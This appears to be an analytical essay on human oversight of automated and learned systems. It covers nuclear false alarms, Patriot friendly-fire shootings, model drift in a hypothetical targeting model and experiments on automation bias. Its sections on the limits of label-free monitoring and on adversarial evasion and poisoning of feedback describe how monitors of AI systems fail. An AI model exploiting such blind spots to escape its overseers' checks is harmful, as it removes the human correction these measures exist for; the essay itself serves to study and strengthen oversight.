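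The repairs dealt with both causes. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a separate $16 million test centre and line-check messages that no longer looked like warnings of an attack. SAC also told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting crews.

A false alarm nearly reached President Carter, according to a second-hand account in the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defense secretary. William Odom, a military aide, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June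 1980 US false alarms* links them to 3 June 1980, when the first false display appeared at about 2:26 a.m.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre near Moscow that checked such warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the likely cause of the false alarm as sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana when the sun, clouds and satellite lined up.

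Petrov judged the alarm false because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to be massive. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he spent most of his time refining the warning system's software, and that the system had entered service before it was fully ready. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that a reflection could not look like a launch from both satellites at once.

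Petrov's decision may not have been the only thing that prevented a war. Several levels of command were above his, and Soviet forces would probably have waited for nuclear explosions before launching.

### What these cases can prove

The false alarms show that people can reject a convincing machine error under great pressure. It helped that the officers in each case had some evidence that did not come from the faulty part. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the "human part" had worked properly and that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. GAO was less reassured and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

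The cases cannot show how reliable human judgement is. There were four main alarms, two of them from the same fault. Even with a 1 in 4 chance of a disastrous mistake each time, people would have got through all four about 32 percent of the time. The record is also selective, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left no archive, and the survivors might never have learned that the alarm was false. The record would therefore look much the same whether people had excellent judgement or were just lucky.

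The cases also don't show whether officers would recognize a real attack, since none occurred. Someone who dismissed every alarm would have the same perfect record. Petrov's reasoning would have failed against an enemy who did begin with five missiles. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first fed false data into the system.

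According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Bayes' theorem supports the point about a crisis, because officers who already think an attack is likely will find any alarm more convincing, including a false one.

### Official positions on human control

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. It had made a similar commitment with Britain and France that summer. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence act of December 2024 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring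 positive human action to carry out such a decision.

These commitments rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they don't prevent false alarms from misleading the people in control. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that people already base decisions on information that computers have processed. In 1980 the officers could see that the sensors had detected nothing, yet they kept responding to a screen of random numbers. If the screen had shown an AI system's assessment, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached that assessment.

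Human control can also be very limited. Perimeter, a Soviet system developed in the 1980s, was designed for a war in which the leadership had been destroyed. According to the National Security Archive, if conditions such as nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leaders were met, a few people in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit the launch order to the missile force.

### The Patriot in 2003

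The Patriot, which had failed to engage a Scud at Dhahran in 1991, made the opposite error during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot batteries shot down one American and one British aircraft in separate incidents, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a US fighter bombed the radar of a Patriot battery that was mistakenly tracking it.

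The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, investigated two cases in which the Patriot missile system mistook an aircraft for a missile. The Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, although it could defend itself against missiles that home in on radar. It classified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

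Base rates help explain how this could happen to a system that otherwise did well. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, over 4,000 for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching the sky, the board estimated there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. The batteries shot down only about 1 friendly flight in 20,000, but those flights were 2 of the 11 targets in the board's account.

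The Patriot also operated in conditions its designers had not planned for. It ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board considered this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. An operator who accepts the software's classification adds no independent check, just as a second sensor with the same faults adds none.

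The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. These changes would help only if operators had other information to check the classification against, and they often had little. Communication between air defence systems was poor, and a battery could be "very much alone". The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft also performed very badly. This problem had already shown up in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board did not have enough data to establish the exact causes of the shootings.

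## Why a learned system needs continuing feedback

A learned system needs continuing feedback, even after it does well in tests. Feedback is ground truth about the system's outputs that reaches someone able to correct the system or its data. Discovering a failure helps only if someone then corrects it, and nobody corrected the Patriot missile system's trouble identifying friendly aircraft.

### What counts as feedback

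Suppose the air force's engineers monitor the building model, which means they watch its inputs and outputs. They notice that the pictures have become smokier and that the model is labelling twice as many buildings military. Monitoring can reveal that something has changed, but not which labels are wrong. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to mean any measurement of a system in use, which would include feedback.

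Approval is a person's agreement to act on an output. An officer who sees only the picture can judge whether the label looks plausible, but does not know what is inside the building. If officers approve 96 percent of the labels, that figure measures how often they agree with the model, which may differ considerably from how often the model is right.

Validation before use does compare outputs with known answers, but only once. The answers for the 1,000 test pictures describe peacetime.

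### The argument and its premises

The argument for continuing feedback is that what a system learned holds for the conditions it was trained under, but those conditions change, sometimes in ways that can't be detected from the inputs. If this is true, people can know that the system still works only by continuing to check whether its answers are right.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, had developed the model, and many American hospitals were already using it. The researchers compared the model's alerts with what happened to patients over about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and it performed much worse than Epic had reported.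 The study shows that a model can perform badly in a new place, but not that it gets worse over time.

Vela and colleagues examined 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields and found that performance had degraded over time in 91 percent of them. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review that describes the study, cautions that decline is a risk rather than a certainty and that the figure does not predict what share of pathology tools will degrade. A model that reads printed digits might work unchanged for decades, but medicine changes faster. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the examples of new laboratory instruments, which shift the measured values, and new treatment guidelines, which change how those values relate to patients' outcomes.

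### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change in the world, or in the cases a system handles, that makes what the system learned less accurate. It can affect the inputs, the base rate, or the relation between the inputs and the correct answers.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the building model relies almost entirely on whether there are trucks outside. Of the 1,000 buildings in the peacetime test, 200 had trucks outside, and 190 of those were military. Only 10 of the 800 buildings without trucks were military. The model labels the 200 buildings with trucks as military and the other 800 as civilian, and is right about 980 of them.

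Smoke over the city causes drift in the inputs. The pictures look different, but a building with trucks outside is as likely to be military as before. Engineers can detect this kind of drift without ground truth. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes one method, which is to train a second model to tell old inputs from recent ones. If that model does better than guessing, the inputs have changed. This does not show whether the change matters, since a new camera could alter every picture without making any label wrong.

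A drift in the base rate is a change in the share of buildings that are military. In the test, the model labelled 95 percent of military buildings and 1.25 percent of civilian ones as military. Suppose the opponent withdraws and leaves only 20 military buildings among the next 1,000. At those rates, the model will correctly label 19 of them but will also label about 12 civilian buildings as military. The share of its military labels that are correct falls from 95 percent to about 61 percent.

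Engineers can estimate this change from the outputs alone. If s is the share of buildings that the model labels military and b is the base rate, then

s = 0.95b + 0.0125(1 − b)

The share s has fallen from 20 percent to about 3.1 percent, which gives a base rate of 2 percent. But the formula assumes that military buildings look the same as before. If all 200 were still there but better camouflage left the model able to recognize only 21, it would label about 31 buildings military, including 10 civilian ones. The share would again be 3.1 percent, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the opponent had left. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research on medical AI by Roschewitz and colleagues, who found that mistaking one of these kinds of drift for the other, and adjusting the model accordingly, could worsen its calibration.

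Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and truth, so the same pictures come to mean something different. Suppose the opponent moves 90 of its stores into buildings without trucks but leaves the old trucks where they are, and families shelter in the 90 buildings it has left.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with trucks outside | 200 | 200 |
| Military buildings among them | 190 | 100 |
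| Buildings without trucks | 800 | 800 |
| Military buildings among them | 10 | 100 |
| Buildings the model labels military | 200 | 200 |
| Correct labels | 980 | 800 |

Accuracy has dropped from 98 to 80 percent, and half the buildings labelled military are now full of civilians. The pictures, the labels, the model's confidence and the 20 percent base rate are all the same as before, so only someone who finds out what is inside the buildings can discover the change.

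### Can monitoring replace ground truth?

A monitor that uses only a model's inputs, outputs and confidence cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of inputs the same, however sophisticated the monitor is. The model calculates its outputs and confidence from the inputs, so their distributions also stay the same, as does the chance of an alarm. If the monitor gives a false alarm in 5 percent of months before the change, it will also raise an alarm in 5 percent of months afterwards.

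When the inputs do change, the monitor has something to work with, but there is a limit:

chance of detecting the change − chance of a false alarm ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) states a version of this result for models that rank company shares. When d is 0, no summary of the model's error predictions beats chance.

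*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept drift in two fields and found that none of its indicators changed. This result follows from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software worked as intended.

Some researchers nevertheless report success without ground truth. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) present a method from American Express that they say detects concept drift accurately. Such a method can work whenever the change also affects the data it monitors, as many real changes do. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes a study of 143,049 patients in seven hospitals, in which a monitor detected harmful changes without using outcomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, updating the model when the monitor raised an alarm gave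 better results than leaving it unchanged. The reported gain was 0.44 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. An improvement is more credible than a gain of that size, which covers nearly the whole range from guessing to perfection.

Conditions can change without any visible change in a system's inputs, but how much this matters depends on the task. A pandemic changes the mix of patients as well as their outcomes, and nobody tries to make the records look normal, so the records can reveal the change. In war, an opponent has a strong reason to keep changes from showing up in the images a system relies on.

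The model's confidence is also a poor substitute for ground truth. According to Air Force Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions in 2021, but its stated confidence was 90 percent. The general who described the result blamed the training data.

### Do large general models need less feedback?

A large general model is trained on such varied data that smoke or a new camera may reduce its accuracy only slightly. Users can also give it new facts in a prompt without retraining it. For example, an analyst could write that the opponent now keeps missiles in buildings without trucks, and the model could use that information immediately.

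But somebody first has to find out where the missiles are, and that requires ground truth. General models can therefore reduce the need for retraining much more than the need for feedback.

A hospital's system may also behave differently because the supplier has replaced the model, even if the hospital never retrains anything. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Rao and colleagues consider their findings particularly relevant to the most advanced generative systems, and they report that evaluators often have no reliable reference for deciding whether a language model's output is correct.

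### What corrupts feedback

Even regular ground truth can be misleading, especially if it covers only the cases that people acted on. Suppose the air force bombs the 200 buildings labelled military after the opponent has moved. It may eventually learn that half of them held civilians. Nobody examines the 800 buildings labelled civilian, so the 100 military ones among them remain undiscovered. If engineers train the next version only on the bombed buildings, they will be training it on a sample the old model selected.

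Hospitals face a similar problem with software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. They usually check quality by looking for discrepancies between readings, but *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this is impossible if no radiologist reads the image. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. It warns against relying on reports of harm, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

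The air force could likewise draw a random sample of the buildings labelled civilian and check them by other means, such as intercepted messages or local informants. Since 1 in 8 of these buildings is now military, a sample of 24 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one military building.

Acting on an output can also destroy or change the evidence of whether it was correct. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, the hospital's records may count the alert as false. In war, a strike may leave only rubble for analysts to judge from the air. If they take the burnt trucks as proof of military use, they will record all 200 strikes as correct when only 100 were. GAO found this kind of weakness in the Army's claims for the Patriot missile after the Gulf War.

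Better assessment requires staff, but Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that in early 2026 the US defense secretary cut the team that assesses civilian casualties for American forces in the Middle East from ten people to one.

Late feedback describes a situation that may no longer exist. If investigators need six weeks to establish what a building was, and the opponent changes its methods every four weeks, each correction will concern a method the opponent has already abandoned. Retraining on those findings could make the model worse.

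Opponents can also attack the feedback. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack by fraudsters. In evasion, they change their methods while keeping the inputs looking normal, which defeats monitors that use no ground truth. In poisoning, they corrupt what the system learns, which makes checks against ground truth unreliable when the ground truth arrives late. Leaving the trucks outside emptied buildings is evasion. The opponent could poison the data by storing fuel in an empty warehouse, so that a large explosion convinces analysts that the strike hit a munitions store.

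Finally, a system's outputs can become training data. Suppose the air force enters the model's labels in its target database, and engineers later use the database to train a replacement. The new model will also learn that trucks mean a military building. If the engineers test it on other entries from the same database, it could score 100 percent, although only 80 percent of those entries are correct. To prevent this, they need to record where every label came from and test only against labels established independently of the model.

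### How many cases people must check

Even honest and prompt feedback takes time to reveal a modest decline. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁. Engineers want at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if accuracy has not changed, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it has. The approximate number of cases they must check is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

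The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 and 80 percent. For a fall from 95 to 90 percent, n is about 150. Among 150 cases, the engineers should expect 7 or 8 errors if accuracy is still 95 percent, and 15 if it has fallen to 90 percent.

| Fall in accuracy | Checked cases needed | Time at ten cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | about 20 | 2 months |
| 95% to 90% | about 150 | 15 months |
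| 95% to 93% | about 820 | almost 7 years |
| 99% to 98% | about 790 | more than 6 years |

Ten cases a month is an invented figure, and a force that has to establish what was inside a bombed building may be able to check fewer. A fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 percent doubles the error rate, and the model could label many thousands of buildings in the 15 months before anyone had good evidence of the fall.

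The table also assumes that the checked cases are a random sample and independent. If each month's ten cases come from one town, and the correlation within towns is 0.1, the earlier correction for clusters multiplies the required number of cases by 1.9, which extends the 15 months to more than two years.

Engineers can save some time by updating a running total after each case instead of waiting for all 150. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites research that used this method, called CUSUM, to monitor medical AI. To detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, engineers add ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, for each error and subtract 0.054 for each correct answer, keeping the total at or above zero. They raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold, such as 3. While accuracy is 95 percent, the total tends to fall back to zero. At 90 percent it rises by an average of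 only 0.02 per case, so an alarm would still typically take more than 100 cases, or most of a year.

Engineers can combine monitoring with ground truth, using monitoring to decide which cases to check and ground truth to find out what happened in them. *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025) cites research in which methods that used a little ground truth outperformed methods that used none. Engineers should still choose some cases at random, because if they check only the pictures that a monitor flags as unusual, they will miss buildings whose pictures look normal but whose labels are wrong.

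Pan and colleagues list tracking errors on sentinel cases as another safeguard. The air force could regularly run its model on buildings whose use it already knows. This would quickly expose a bad software update, but it would reveal a change in the opponent's methods only if the known buildings included some that the opponent had recently occupied.

### Monitoring in hospitals

Hospitals can often find out whether a prediction was right, because patients stay for days and doctors record what happens to them. Even so, feedback on medical AI is far from routine. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes many proposed ways to detect drift but only a few recent reports of monitoring in practice.

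The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates AI in medical devices, is still gathering information. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks, neither of which can predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The document explicitly proposes no new policy, but asks hospitals and manufacturers how they measure performance in use, what prompts a closer investigation and how they respond to a decline. Comments were due by 1 December 2025.

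The American Hospital Association replied that the agency should concentrate on higher-risk devices and address the lack of infrastructure and resources for monitoring, according to 24x7. The association has a stake in this because it represents the organizations that would do much of the monitoring, but its concern is reasonable, since someone has to pay the radiologist who rereads X-rays that are almost all normal.

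In a NIST report, Rao and colleagues found similar obstacles across other industries. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants reported that they lacked good ground truth, had trouble detecting drift and often did not know how to respond to anomalies. Some organizations avoid monitoring because it is expensive, and companies have little incentive to share reports of failures. The report documents these problems but does not test solutions.

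When feedback reveals a decline, retraining is not always the right response. If a hospital's new scanner has the wrong settings, for example, someone should correct the settings. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospitals set thresholds in advance for investigating a tool and for suspending it. They should look for the cause before retraining, and keep the old version so that they can restore it. After retraining, engineers need feedback on the new version to find out whether the problem is fixed.

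### Updating models in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best evidence that armed forces can get feedback during a war. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how developers in Ukraine adapt their models, drawing on interviews by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) with Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

One example is Zvook, a network of microphones that recognizes drones and missiles by their sound. When a new weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates all the stations remotely. The team can quickly confirm what made a sound because an incoming drone is easy to identify once it arrives.

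But Zvook could also receive selective feedback. Ukraine keeps many radars off to hide them from Russian attack and turns them on mainly when the microphones detect something. If the microphones miss a drone, those radars may be off and miss it too. People will still find out about the drone if it hits something, but perhaps not if it was only taking pictures.

Drift also affected models built by Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry. In 2022 the team trained them to recognize Russian vehicles in footage from fixed roadside cameras. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, the vehicles largely stopped using those roads and the models became much less useful. The team switched to drone footage, in which vehicles appear at different sizes and from different angles. It wrote common rules for labelling and built a separate test set that includes tanks that are camouflaged,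 in bushes or under anti-drone nets.

Avengers found that small models for particular kinds of footage were much more accurate than one general model. That counts against the idea that a general model can do everything, although general models have improved considerably since.

The supply of data is now very large. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports ministry figures of more than 50,000 video streams a month, with new training data added daily. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the ministry's collection at over 5 million labelled frames. British companies can train models on the data but can't download them, and Ukraine delays the data's release to protect its troops. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that Ukrainian companies have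 had a similar service since January 2026. Russia's defence ministry has announced its own platform, with more than 40 organizations taking part, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

More data has not made the systems highly accurate. In 2025 Ukraine's ministry said that Avengers could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video streams. In 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker quoted in the Air Force Times article said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. The two figures are for different tasks, so both may be right. Both also depend on people knowing which targets were there, so they would leave out any vehicle that both the software and the analysts missed.

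Accounts of the drones' abilities also conflict. CSIS reports that they recognize targets at an average distance of 1 kilometre in combat. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes a developer who said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognize targets at 500 metres. It describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Such footage is useful feedback because it shows both the intended target and what the drone hit.

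The hypothetical air force would not have all of Ukraine's advantages. Ukrainian developers have had years of continuous fighting in which to collect data, and a week is a short time in a war that long. The air force plans to label several thousand buildings within hours on the opening day, before any feedback can arrive.

Ground truth is also easier to obtain for the Ukrainian models, which mostly detect vehicles and weapons. A person who examines clear footage can usually tell a tank from a truck, but a closer look at a roof may not show whether the building is a headquarters or a school.

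## What human judgement adds and where it fails

Most plans for using learned systems in dangerous work include a person who checks the output. The check helps only if that person catches the system's errors without overruling it too often when it is right.

### Four jobs for people

People do four jobs with the hypothetical building model. Before training, analysts label pictures as military or civilian. They can discard bad pictures and settle doubtful cases, but the model will learn any mistake they make consistently. If they take every fenced compound for a barracks, the model will label fenced compounds as military.

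During development, raters judge outputs, for example by reading two written assessments of the same building and choosing the better one. They can catch faults visible on the page, such as a contradiction, but they usually miss false statements they cannot check.

Once the war begins, an officer approves or rejects each label before anyone acts on it. Of all these people, only the officer can stop a particular strike. The officer may know something the picture doesn't show, such as that a clinic moved in last week, but often has little time and no other information.

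Auditors examine a sample of decisions afterwards, with more time and better sources. They can discover that a whole category of labels is wrong. Their findings come too late for the buildings in the sample but can prevent the same mistake with later buildings.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

An experienced officer may reject a label because something about it feels wrong. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when such a feeling deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often flawed, while Klein had studied experts who make good ones, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

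In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory. Intuition can be reliable only if the environment contains regular cues and the person has had enough practice to learn them, which usually requires good feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. In Philip Tetlock's long-running study of long-range political forecasting, by contrast, experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible.

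In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. The physician didn't wash between patients, so the examinations spread the disease and the predictions kept coming true.

Rare military decisions mostly meet neither condition. An officer can spend a career in missile warning without seeing an attack. Feedback on strikes is often late or missing, and opponents plant false cues. Exercises offer practice and prompt feedback, but the officer learns the cues that colleagues built into them.

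Military judgement is more reliable in some tasks than in others. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. One person may do both kinds of work on the same picture. Counting the trucks outside a building is photo interpretation, while deciding what the building is for is closer to intelligence analysis. Kahneman and Klein believe most professionals are expert in only some of their tasks.

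People can't tell which tasks those are by how sure they feel, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Kahneman learned this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain.

Experts are also inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality-test scores, then built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people, unlike formulas, don't always give the same answer to the same scores.

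### The arithmetic of review

In an invented example, the building model is wrong about 2 percent of 1,000 buildings, or 20. An officer who catches 90 percent of errors, whatever their source, misses 2.

Now suppose that half of the 20 errors come from an out-of-date record that the officer also trusts. The officer catches 9 of the other 10 errors but none of those caused by the record, so 11 remain. Catching 99 percent of the other errors would still leave about 10, and so would adding a second officer who consulted the same record.

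Reviewers also reject correct labels. If the officer wrongly overrules 5 percent of the model's 980 correct labels, the review adds 49 errors. Even with an independent officer who misses only 2 of the model's 20 errors, the total rises from 20 to 51.

Let e be the model's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. With only two possible labels, the error rate after review is

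e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces the number of errors only if f is less than eh/(1 − e). With the numbers above, the officer can wrongly overrule at most about 1 correct label in 54. This limit tightens as the model improves, which makes it harder for a person to reduce errors by overruling it. If the model makes only 1 error in 1,000, the limit is about 1 in 1,100.

But errors are rarely equally bad. An air force might accept sparing dozens of military buildings to avoid bombing a few civilian ones, and the officer's 49 mistakes could then be acceptable. If a missile defence crew overruled a correct warning, the consequences would be much worse.

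### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, Patriot crews accepted the software's mistaken classification of friendly aircraft. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

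Accidents don't show which tendency is more common, so researchers have turned to experiments. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and were told that the adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They could keep or change their answer.

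People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time when the advice came from AI. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence.

How often participants changed their answers is an imperfect measure of bias. The advice was right only about half the time, regardless of the note's content, and participants could not have known this. They also got only 53 percent of the practice questions right, when guessing would give 50 percent, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice.

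Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had also attended university. The comparison is fairest for pictures clear enough for participants to check the advice themselves. When the AI was wrong about one of these, cadets changed to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. These figures are adjusted for skill in the practice rounds and other differences. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or an AI.

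This is encouraging, but it does not prove that training made the difference. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and only 45 percent of the invited cadets completed it. In *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (Defense One, 2026), Horowitz said that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

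Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure probably overstates aversion to AI advice, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice and needed no change. It is based on 516 cadet trials, which is almost exactly the total number of easier trials in which cadets would have received AI advice.

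Better evidence of aversion comes from researchers who built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias.

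The result is hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli operators approved some suggestions from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the error levels commanders had chosen to accept. People may also be more careful when researchers are watching. Reluctance to approve a strike is not the same as skill at spotting a wrong target, and the closing of the gap doesn't show that the added detail made decisions more accurate.

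Other experiments suggest that people may undervalue a machine's advice and still make less effort because of it. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations of decisions about lethal force, and the results suggest that people sometimes ignore an AI tool's data.

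Experiments therefore give little support to the common claim that officers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But most of these experiments were short and no lives were at stake, so they provide little evidence about an officer in the tenth hour of a shift who has not seen an error all day.

### Missing what is rare

People are bad at finding things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this on radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, as WBUR (2011) reports. They mixed 100 mammograms with known answers, half of them showing cancer, into the radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. They missed 30 percent of the cancers, compared with 12 percent when they read the same 100 scans in one sitting. Wolfe stressed that the important result is the difference between the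 two rates, and that the 30 percent does not measure the hospital's normal performance.

When a target is rare, people demand more evidence before reporting it and stop searching sooner, according to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026). *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in an airport-security smartphone game and found that players were very poor at detecting the items that appeared least often.

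An officer who reviews a good model's output faces the same problem, because the officer is looking for errors and errors are rare. If their rarity cut the share the officer catches from 90 to 70 percent, 6 of the 20 errors would remain instead of 2. Improving the model makes its errors rarer still. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people accepted more wrong advice from a consistently accurate machine than from one whose accuracy varied.

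In some laboratory experiments, however, people who were allowed to correct their last answer caught many of their own misses, which suggests that they had seen the target and responded too fast. This is a good reason to give reviewers an undo button. Haste is a less convincing explanation for the mammogram results, since radiologists work more slowly than the participants in these experiments.

A second look also helps less than one might expect. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. When the displays mixed two kinds of target, people missed the same target both times in 12.8 percent of cases, compared with the 6.8 percent expected if the misses were independent.

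### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, although they usually did better than people alone.

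The results of combining people and AI depended on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. People who are better than the machine at a task are probably also better at judging when to overrule it. According to MIT Sloan, combinations also did well at creating content, where the person and the machine can each do part of the work.

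These experiments are older than today's leading models. If the pattern holds, letting a person overrule the AI will reduce accuracy on more tasks as AI improves. The formula for review also predicts this.

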